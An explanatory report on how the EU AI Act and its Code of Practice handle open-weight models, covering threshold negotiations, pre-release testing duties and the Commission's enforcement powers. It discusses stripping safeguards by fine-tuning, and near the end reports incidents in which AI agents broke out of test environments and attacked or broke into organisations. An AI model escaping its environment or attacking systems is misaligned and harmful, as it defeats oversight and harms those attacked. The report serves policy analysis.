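The compromise looks like a trade in which the upper tier covered more models, based on their compute, while developers below it faced fewer requirements. This is an inference from the drafts, and no negotiator seems to have confirmed it.

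| Actor | Wanted for open models | Got | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The same duties as for closed foundation models | Binding duties, including all the systemic-risk duties for open models above the threshold | Risk and testing duties for open models below it |
| Spanish presidency | In early November, no exemption | Equal treatment of open and closed models above the threshold | Documentation duties for open models below it |
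| European Commission | Two tiers; no separate demand for open models is documented | A deal close to its own text | Its original plan to regulate only uses of AI |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct instead of legal duties, for every model | Codes as a way to show compliance, and the open-source exemption | Their opposition to binding duties for models |
| Open-source developers | Documentation for all models, heavier duties for advanced ones | That structure, plus relief from documentation | Little, since they had accepted heavier duties for advanced models |

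Paul Keller of Open Future, an ally of the developers, criticised the exemption a week after the deal. He argued that the two tiers already gave open-source projects enough room, because well-run projects document their models anyway. The exemption, he said, would let open models be less transparent than closed ones and would attract companies that wanted to avoid documentation while violating the spirit of open licences. He proposed keeping the exemption for AI systems and dropping it for general-purpose models.

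### Who proposed the threshold and the exception

The idea of regulating models by compute came from researchers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Center for AI Governance with the suggestion. The figure in the Spanish draft also had precedents. The same paper points to a prominent July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold, and President Biden's executive order on AI used that number in October 2023 for a reporting requirement.

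Parliament also helped shape the compromise. In early November, the Council wanted the Commission to define the most powerful models in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, but Parliament insisted on criteria in the Act itself, and its lead negotiators suggested a first set. The Commission's text of 19 November then made compute the initial test. Negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26, and the presidency's draft of 28 November is the earliest known official text with a number in it. Someone lowered that number to 10^25 in the following nine days, but there appears to be no public record of who did.

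The same Spanish note is the earliest document with the systemic-risk exception. This doesn't prove Spain invented it, since the presidency was trying to merge several positions and had unpublished drafts from the Commission. The 6 December text lists its changes against the second of these drafts and labels the open-source clause "(new)". That could mean the clause was missing from the Commission's draft, or only that it was new to the Act. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) places the Act's open-source exemption late, in the December deal. This fits the documents for general-purpose models, though Parliament's exemption for open-source components was six months older.

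### Did the threshold spare European firms?

Critics of the Act sometimes claim that negotiators set the threshold where it would bind American companies and spare European ones. The part about American companies is easy to check roughly. OpenAI and Google did not publish the training compute of their largest models, so the first two figures below are estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs. The other two apply the formula 6 × P × D to the parameter (P) and token (D) counts that the developers published.

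| Model, December 2023 | Developer | Weights | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google, United States | Closed | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, United States | Closed | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | Open | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta, United States | Open | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

European models were far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Mistral published the weights of Mixtral, its strongest model, on 8 December, the day the negotiators finished. Mixtral has about 13 billion active parameters and would have needed about 130 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Aleph Alpha's largest model had about 70 billion parameters and would have needed about 24 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as Meta used for Llama 2.

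The models above the threshold were therefore American and closed. Meta's and Mistral's models fell below it. Kazeeva repeats an expert view that the threshold should capture Meta's LLaMA as well as GPT-4, but Llama 2 had used less than a tenth of the necessary compute. In December 2023, the systemic-risk exception applied to no published open model, so it required no immediate sacrifice from governments or companies.

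It is much harder to establish whether negotiators intended this. The November draft set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which would have missed Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 as well as the European models. The lower figure caught both and still spared every European model, as we would expect if the critics were right. But any figure between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 would have divided the models in the table in the same way. So would any sensible attempt to cover only the most advanced models, because American companies had built all of them in late 2023. After the deal, the Commission explained the threshold as a way to cover the most advanced models and said it captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini.

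France's complaint also counts against the claim that the threshold was designed to protect French companies. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) records that France still considered the threshold too low in January 2024. The French government evidently did not think it would protect those companies for long, since a company that plans to catch up with OpenAI must expect to cross any threshold that OpenAI has crossed.

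The negotiators' removal of the user trigger is better evidence that they wanted to spare startups, because a young company with modest compute could plausibly have entered the upper tier by finding 10,000 business customers. They also worried openly about open source. Castro (2024) writes in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* that it remained a point of debate until the final hours because many of Europe's more successful AI startups had released open models. The effort to protect European firms is therefore easier to see in the open-source exemption than in the threshold, although American and Chinese developers with a qualifying licence could use the exemption equally.

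### How the member states came to approve it

The governments still had to approve the final text, and several hesitated. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* names France, Austria, Germany and Italy. Their number mattered because it takes at least four governments, representing more than 35% of the EU's population, to block a law like this one in the Council. Approval requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

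France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the EU's population in 2023, so they needed only one more government of any size, such as Austria's, to block the Act. France, Italy and Austria together had about 30%, so without Germany they would have needed a country the size of Poland or Spain to join them.

Germany dropped its opposition in the last days of January 2024. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law* that Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, had opposed the text but was isolated within his coalition, and that Germany's decision tipped the balance decisively against France. All 27 ambassadors approved the Act on 2 February 2024.

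Accounts differ on how much France obtained in return. Foo reports that France secured conditions to protect business secrets and to reduce the administrative burden on high-risk systems. Open Future says France simply backed down on its two remaining objections to the rules for models, which were the breadth of the copyright summary and the low threshold. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* quotes the French finance ministry as saying it had come round "because we have been heard". A declaration accompanied the vote, but the definition of models with systemic risk did not change. A source said France would closely watch how the Commission drafted its delegated acts, which can change the threshold.

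The unanimous vote is poor evidence of what each government wanted for open weights. A government that expects to lose gains little from voting no, and may do better to accept assurances and join the majority. The Act also covered facial recognition, banned practices, copyright and high-risk systems, so a government could dislike its treatment of open models and still want it to pass. The positions governments took before they had to settle are better evidence. In November, three governments representing nearly half the EU's population opposed binding duties for models in general. None is on record as singling out the systemic-risk exception, then or in January.

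That silence has several possible explanations. Governments may have agreed that a very capable model needs the same safeguards whether or not its weights are public. They may have thought the exception too remote to fight over, since it applied to no existing open model. Or France may have concentrated on the threshold because a higher one would have protected both open and closed models. The proposed obligations were also mild. Even under the stricter November drafts, developers of the most powerful models would have had to assess risks, report incidents and secure their systems. The Spanish draft neither banned publishing weights nor required a permit for it, so no government had to decide whether to accept such a restriction.

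## What must the developer of a systemic-risk model do before releasing its weights?

A developer that plans to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights from theft until they are public. It does not need permission to publish. The closest thing to a limit on release is in a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves.

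Developers of closed models have the same duties, but some of the usual ways to meet them depend on control over the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay, and keep the model secure. The duty to assess and mitigate risks covers the model's development, release and use by anyone, so a provider has to consider what strangers might do with copies it can't control. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation above all before the model first reaches the market. Assessment and mitigation should continue for as long as the model is in use.

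None of the four duties mentions open weights. Recital 110 comes closer, listing "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" (the safeguards built into a model) among the factors that influence systemic risk. Two developers with identical models, one open and one closed, therefore have the same duties but may have to reach different conclusions about the risk. Unlike recital 104, recital 110 allows a developer or regulator to conclude that publishing a model makes it more dangerous.

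### The Code of Practice

Article 55 contains few details about methods. Most of the details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

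A provider must comply with Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that doesn't follow the Code must explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to the model. Signatories can show compliance more easily, although following the Code is not conclusive evidence of it.

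A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. In it, the signatory must also estimate when it will have a model riskier than any it has now, and state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence over decisions to release. The framework is due within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market.

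The framework also sets trigger points for quick evaluations between the full ones. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training compute or a level of user access. A company with a hosted model can admit a thousand users, test again and then admit more. When a developer publishes weights, access goes from a few selected people to everyone at once, so any evaluation that might change the decision to release has to come before the upload.

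### Which risks the provider must consider

The European Commission's Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.
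- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or senior decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure, and write scenarios of how each risk might materialise.

The definition of loss of control presumably concerns control by people in general, including whoever runs each copy of an open model, and those people can still turn their copy off. The wording fits open models awkwardly, though, because a developer that publishes weights can't shut down the copies, so on a literal reading the risk occurs on the day of release.

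An appendix to the Code repeats the two factors from recital 110 as possible sources of risk. It also lists features that help make a risk systemic, including harm that is hard to reverse and harm that a few people can cause on a large scale. Public weights make both kinds of harm worse for cyber offence and weapons, because an attacker can work on a private copy that no company monitors and nobody can take away after the first attack.

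### Testing the model without its guardrails

Signatories to the Code must measure what the model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, a process the Code calls elicitation. Their testers must be at least as skilled as the misusers in the relevant scenario.

This standard is stricter for an open model because someone who has the weights can fine-tune them on anything, connect the model to any tools and run it for as long as they can pay for the hardware. Someone misusing a hosted model can only send it prompts and perhaps fine-tune it through a service that the developer supervises. To match what a misuser could do with the weights, the developer has to attack its own safeguards by fine-tuning before release, then measure what the model can do without them. The Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what safeguards should withstand, and requires providers to consider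 how likely a safeguard is to become less effective.

The provider must then compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have elicited its full abilities. The two results can differ widely for a hosted model, but they should be similar for an open model whose refusals are easy to remove. For such an open model, the test of full abilities gives the more realistic estimate of what an attacker would have.

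The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Evaluators need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one not trained to refuse anything, even if the developer never intends to publish it.

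### The decision whether to publish

For each of the four named risks, a signatory defines "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be above what the model can currently do. In an invented example for cyber offence, a tier 1 model can exploit publicly known vulnerabilities, a tier 2 model can find and exploit new ones in common software, and a tier 3 model can attack a well-defended network without human help. The signatory's framework describes the safeguards that would be needed at each tier.

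The Code lets each provider set its own limit on acceptable risk, but the provider must justify its criteria and add a safety margin. The margin should allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that users circumvent or switch off. An open model needs a wider margin for all three, because the provider can't add safeguards to other people's copies if its assessment turns out to be wrong.

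Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them to an acceptable level and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, restrict it through the licence, withdraw it or recall it.

An open release could fail at this step even if a hosted release of the same model passes. Suppose a model reaches tier 3, and the provider's framework accepts that tier only if the provider can detect and block attacks. The provider could offer the model on its own servers with monitoring, but publishing the weights would violate the framework. This does restrict open release, but the provider wrote the tiers itself, and a more lenient framework might allow it. The AI Office sees the framework but does not have to approve it first.

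The rest of the Code treats publication as a normal choice. Several provisions mention models whose parameters are publicly available for download, and none requires special justification for publishing them.

### Which safeguards still work after publication

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given "the model's release and distribution strategy". An open-weight developer can't meet this standard by copying the safeguards of a hosted service. The table lists example safeguards from the Code and how releasing the weights would likely affect each one.

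| Safeguard | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Still works at first, but others can train the model on the missing material |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Works only on services that choose to run the filters |
| Training the model to refuse some requests | Users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning |
| Staged access | Ends on publication |
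| Tools that help others reduce the risk | Still useful to people who want them |
| Quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour | Would apply only to unmodified copies |
| Identification and incident monitoring for AI agents | Depends on whoever runs the copy |

The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that tests had found people can remove the safeguards on open models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes such changes as cheap and easy. It also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training when they fine-tuned the model for another purpose.

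Data filtering looks like the best of these options for an open model because it keeps some of the dangerous knowledge out of the model. It is also the hardest to add late, since a developer that finds a problem in its final tests may have to repeat much of the training. Filtering probably helps more with specialised knowledge of pathogens than with hacking, because repairing software takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

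The European Commission's Code gives "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as one form of staged access. This is its most direct passage on delaying an open release, but the delay is only an example of a safeguard, so providers don't have to use it. A developer could host the model for a few months, look for misuse and then publish the weights. Mistral previewed Large 4 before publishing the weights, although it may have had other reasons.

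A hosted trial can reveal unforeseen uses. It shows less about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards, because they can't remove them during the trial. A provider whose original assessment covered only the hosted version would probably need a new assessment before publishing the weights, since the Code requires a full one before a deliberate change that undermines the earlier justification.

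### Protecting weights that will soon be public

A developer must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The Act's *Recital 115* lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers. Signatories to the Code choose which attackers they aim to resist, but must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code uses this term for attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The required measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and limits on who can access the model.

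The company has reason to guard the weights even if it plans to give them away. If someone steals them in May, the company loses control of them before it has finished the tests it will use to decide whether to release them in July. It may also have versions that it never plans to publish, such as the one without refusals that it prepared for the evaluators.

The Code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. Each strong open release can therefore lower the security standard for weaker models at other companies, whether open or closed.

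### The report, and a shortcut for similar models

Before release, the provider writes a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the provider has to explain why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it decided to proceed. The report also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail.

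The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model is on the market. A provider that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The delay matters little for a hosted model, because the provider can still change or withdraw it after the Office has read the details. But people could be downloading an open model's weights for three weeks before the Office sees the full test results.

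Under the European Commission's Code, a provider does not need external evaluators for a given risk, before or after release, if it can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for that risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or the reference model's provider must have completed the full assessment and reported to the AI Office. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. Its other characteristics, including its safeguards, must not make it materially riskier.

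A developer therefore can't use the shortcut just because someone else has already published an equally capable model. If that model appeared after July 2025 and its developer never completed the assessment, it doesn't qualify as a reference. The developer using the shortcut also needs enough information to assess the other model fully, which a download page rarely provides. A hosted model is also a poor reference for an open one, because its safety may depend on filters and monitoring that are lost when weights are published.

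If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. Thousands of people could already have downloaded an open-weight model by the time its developer learns that it needed more testing.

### Monitoring and incidents after release

Signatories must monitor their models after release. Access to users' requests makes this easier, but many of the methods listed in the Code work without it. A developer can collect feedback, pay people who report flaws, support independent research, and search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. If the developer also sells its own service that uses the model, it must monitor the model there.

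Open weights make some of this easier, because researchers can study the model without asking for an account and the Code accepts publication as one way to give independent evaluators access. The provider must still arrange access to the version with the fewest safeguards if it hasn't published that version. One of the listed methods, monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, applies only to models whose weights are not public.

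The Code's final text requires "appropriate" monitoring of every model. This gives an open-weight developer some leeway to do what is feasible, but it must still monitor its model. Özcan and colleagues write that the Code acknowledges how difficult open models are to monitor and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, but the final text contains no such concession.

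The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, and starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

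These deadlines apply even if the model was only indirectly involved or the provider only has good reason to suspect that it was involved. The provider must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Incident reporting is weaker for open models because it depends on the developer knowing about the incident. An attacker who runs a copy at home sends nothing to the developer, who may first hear of the incident from the police or the press, or may never hear of it. The final report should analyse the causes, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, but an open-weight developer will often have neither. The Code accepts information "to the best of their knowledge", so the developer can submit an incomplete report without breaking its commitment, but the AI Office will learn less from it.

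### A worked timeline

Suppose a company decides on 11 January 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights on 1 July. It has signed the Code and has a cluster as large as the one Mistral used for Large 4, so training would take about 73 days at 50% utilisation. The company chooses the dates for training, testing and release, and the Act and the Code set the deadlines.

| Date | What happens or falls due |
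|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company decides on the training run and knows it will exceed 10^25 FLOP |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 22 February | Framework due, if the company notified on the last day; the AI Office must have access within five business days |
| 1 March | Training starts; quick evaluations follow at the chosen trigger points, and the company protects the weights |
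| Mid-May | Training ends |
| Mid-May to mid-June | Full evaluations, internal and external |
| Late June | The company decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| 1 July | It publishes the weights; Model Report due |
| About 22 July | Latest date for the full report if the company qualifies for the delay |
| 1 January 2028 | Updated report due if this is still among the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
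| 1 July 2028 | Latest date to reassess the framework |
| July 2037 | Earliest date to discard the technical documentation |

A hosted preview in the EU would bring several of these dates forward. If the company opened one on 1 June, it would be placing the model on the market that day, so the framework, the full assessment and the report would have to be ready by then.

The company's own criteria could stop the project at three points, including during training, since Measure 4.2 also covers development. If a test in April shows the model approaching a tier that the company can't manage, the company has to deal with the problem before it continues.

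The decision in late June matters most for open release. If the evaluators remove the model's refusals and find that it can break into well-defended networks, the company's framework bars it from publishing the model. The company could instead host the model with monitoring, publish a less capable one, or retrain it and test again. It could also revise the framework, if it records the change and can justify the new criteria to the AI Office.

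After 1 July, the company can do little about copies that already exist, even if a later assessment fails. Suppose it learns on 1 September that criminals used a fine-tuned copy in a serious cyberattack. It must send an initial report by 6 September and reconsider whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it can take down its own download page, ask other sites to do the same, publish a safer version and warn likely targets, but the criminals will still have their copy.

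### Can an open-weight developer comply?

Some people hold that thorough evaluation before release is enough, and the Code gives them good arguments. It includes a rule for when the security measures end and suggests withholding the weights "initially", so it was clearly written with the expectation that some signatories would publish weights. Publication itself was therefore hardly meant to breach the commitments. Much of the monitoring is also possible without control over users.

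A better argument rests on how the tests work. If a developer removes every safeguard that an attacker could remove, gives the model good tools and still finds the risk acceptable, its conclusion doesn't depend on controlling the model later. Most uses of that control, such as blocking users or repairing refusals, then matter less.

The opposing view is that monitoring and correction make sense only if the provider can act on what it learns. The European Commission's guidelines require providers to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including its use after release. A model's abilities can also grow after release if someone builds better tools for it or lets it work longer on each problem. The Code lists both changes as reasons to update the Model Report. An open-weight developer can update the report but can't add safeguards to existing copies of the model. Özcan and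 colleagues would therefore still allow open release, but only if there is credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different models. A developer can comply with Article 55 and release a model's weights if the model would be acceptably safe without its removable safeguards, but it can't honestly do so if the model is acceptable only because someone monitors its users and blocks the dangerous ones. The compute threshold doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

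Developers will probably also argue that a release adds little risk if equally capable weights are already public. That argument is reasonable for a single model. The Code uses similar logic in its security exemption, and it also lets providers consider what other models on the market can do. But if every developer may match the strongest model already published, one careless release lowers the standard for all later ones. The conditions for reference models only partly prevent this, because they restrict the shortcut but not what a provider may argue in a full assessment.

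Evaluators can still be wrong, because they have to predict before release what thousands of people will be able to do with a model over several years, with tools that don't exist yet. A closed provider that finds it has underestimated its model's capabilities can restrict access the same day. An open-weight provider can only allow for that mistake in advance, through its safety margin. The Code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't give a figure.

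## Can the Commission stop or reverse an open release?

The European Commission can order a developer to hold back a model in an emergency, and can require a developer to withdraw one that is already public. It can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, there was no public record of the Commission using either power on any model, open or closed.

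The Act requires notification, not prior approval, so the Commission has to intervene if it wants to prevent a release.

### Requests, evaluations, measures and fines

According to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If those don't resolve its concerns, it can use its formal powers.

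The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may let its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they send.

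Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the AI Office test a model itself, either when the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the weights, the source code and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the testers' actions. The provider is entitled to a decision that specifies the access and the deadline, and it can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

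The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the powers that matter most for open release. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the Union;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

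The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation, but the Act's text oddly sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which is far more drastic. A court would presumably still expect strong evidence, since a withdrawal has to be necessary and appropriate.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. For example, a provider could promise to host a model for six months before publishing the weights.

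Providers also have a right to comment. The clause in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends Article 18 of the EU's general market surveillance regulation to providers. Article 18 gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission back all these powers with fines. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies to all four grounds, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to supply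 information or access.

The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that, though fines must be proportionate. Giving the model away doesn't lower the maximum, which depends on the company's total turnover rather than its earnings from the model.

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

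### Before the weights are public

The Commission's closest thing to a power to block a release comes from the implementing regulation, not the Act itself. Article 5(3) of that regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds that, at first sight, the provider has infringed the Act.

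That last condition limits the power considerably. If a developer has failed to notify the Commission or skipped its safety tests, the infringement is easy to identify. The case is harder when the developer has notified the Commission, tested thoroughly and concluded that the risks are acceptable, because the Commission can't block a model just for being dangerous. It would have to show that the developer had probably failed in its duty to assess and mitigate the risks.

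The Commission could find it easier to stop or reverse a release if the developer has signed the Code of Practice, since signatories promise to release a model only if it meets their own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer that broke its own criteria would have trouble arguing that its mitigation was adequate. If the developer hadn't signed, the Commission would have to argue from the general wording of Article 55.

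A developer might also challenge in court the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Act required the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, but its articles on those subjects don't mention interim measures, so the developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability. The consequences of ignoring an interim order are also unclear, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with measures requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim measures.

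Timing is a more practical difficulty. In the earlier worked timeline, the AI Office would have had more than five months between notification and release to ask questions, but only about two weeks after the main evaluations to obtain the results, understand them and prepare an order.

The Office can find out about problems in other ways. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. An employee who knows their company ignored a bad test result could use the whistleblower tool to alert the Office before the company releases the weights.

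A hosted preview would help the Commission more. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the Office can evaluate it, and withdrawing it is still effective. Mistral previewed Large 4 publicly 23 days before releasing the weights. That is long enough for the ten working days a company has to respond to a proposed measure, but it leaves little time for an evaluation beforehand.

### After copies have spread

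The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall gets the system back or disables it. The developer of an open model can withdraw it but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

| Where the model is | What a withdrawal could achieve |
|---|---|
| The developer's official repository | The developer can delete the files, which stops new downloads there |
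| The developer's own hosted service and products | The developer can shut them down or switch to another model |
| Copies on other download sites | The developer can ask the sites to remove them |
| Other companies' paid hosting | Depends on the licence and on whether the company cooperates |
| Other companies' products built on the model | Many companies may switch models, but Article 93 doesn't oblige them to |
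| Private copies, including fine-tuned ones | Nothing, unless the owner chooses to delete them |

Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission can't use it to order a download site or hosting company to remove someone else's model. It may be able to act against them under other laws. When a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission sent questions about such apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) says it did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But those apps are illegal in the EU, and a model doesn't automatically become illegal for others to share when its developer withdraws it.

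How effective a withdrawal is also depends on the licence. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, grants irrevocable rights, so the developer can't cancel them for people who already have the weights. Mistral, by contrast, could refuse to grant or renew the commercial licence that companies need to offer Large 4 as a service. A licence too restrictive to count as open source under the Act can therefore make a withdrawal more effective.

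The Commission has a little more influence over products. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. They can act against a product that breaks the rules for AI systems, but a product does not break those rules merely because its model has been withdrawn.

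A withdrawal could still do a lot of good if the problem is a defect that ordinary users don't want. Many people use open models through a hosted service or a finished product, and the companies providing these have reason to stop using a withdrawn model to protect their customers and reputations. A withdrawal would do much less against criminals or hostile governments, who have good reason to keep a dangerous model and could have downloaded it on the first day, so only a decision before publication would make much difference against them.

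Fines can't retrieve the weights either, but the prospect of a fine may make a developer more careful before it publishes. If the Commission requested a full recall of an open model, it would struggle to fine the developer for failing, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence and nobody can recall files from strangers' computers. The Commission would have a better case if the developer had left its own download page up or had tested the model carelessly.

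### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date may be that of the announcement, since it was a Saturday and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the enforcement drive on LinkedIn that weekend.

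Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Other accounts give 30 as the total number of requests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the number but would not name the recipients or their countries.

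Chinese firms were among them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Some developers of open models probably received questions, then, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. The open-source exemption wouldn't have protected them from the second set of questions, because it doesn't cover the training-data summary.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company about its duties. Companies don't have to answer a simple request when the AI Office is supervising AI systems, but under Article 91, which covers models, the provider "shall supply the information requested".

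The safety requests followed two incidents in July. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both cases involved models under their developers' control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure environments to test such models itself.

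In October, the Commission was reviewing the replies. Virkkunen said the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she added that she thinks a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. The Act contains no such rule, but the remark suggests she would be open to restricting a release based on the developer's own warnings.

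The Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If that is true of models on a company's own servers, the Commission can expect to learn even less about incidents involving downloaded copies.

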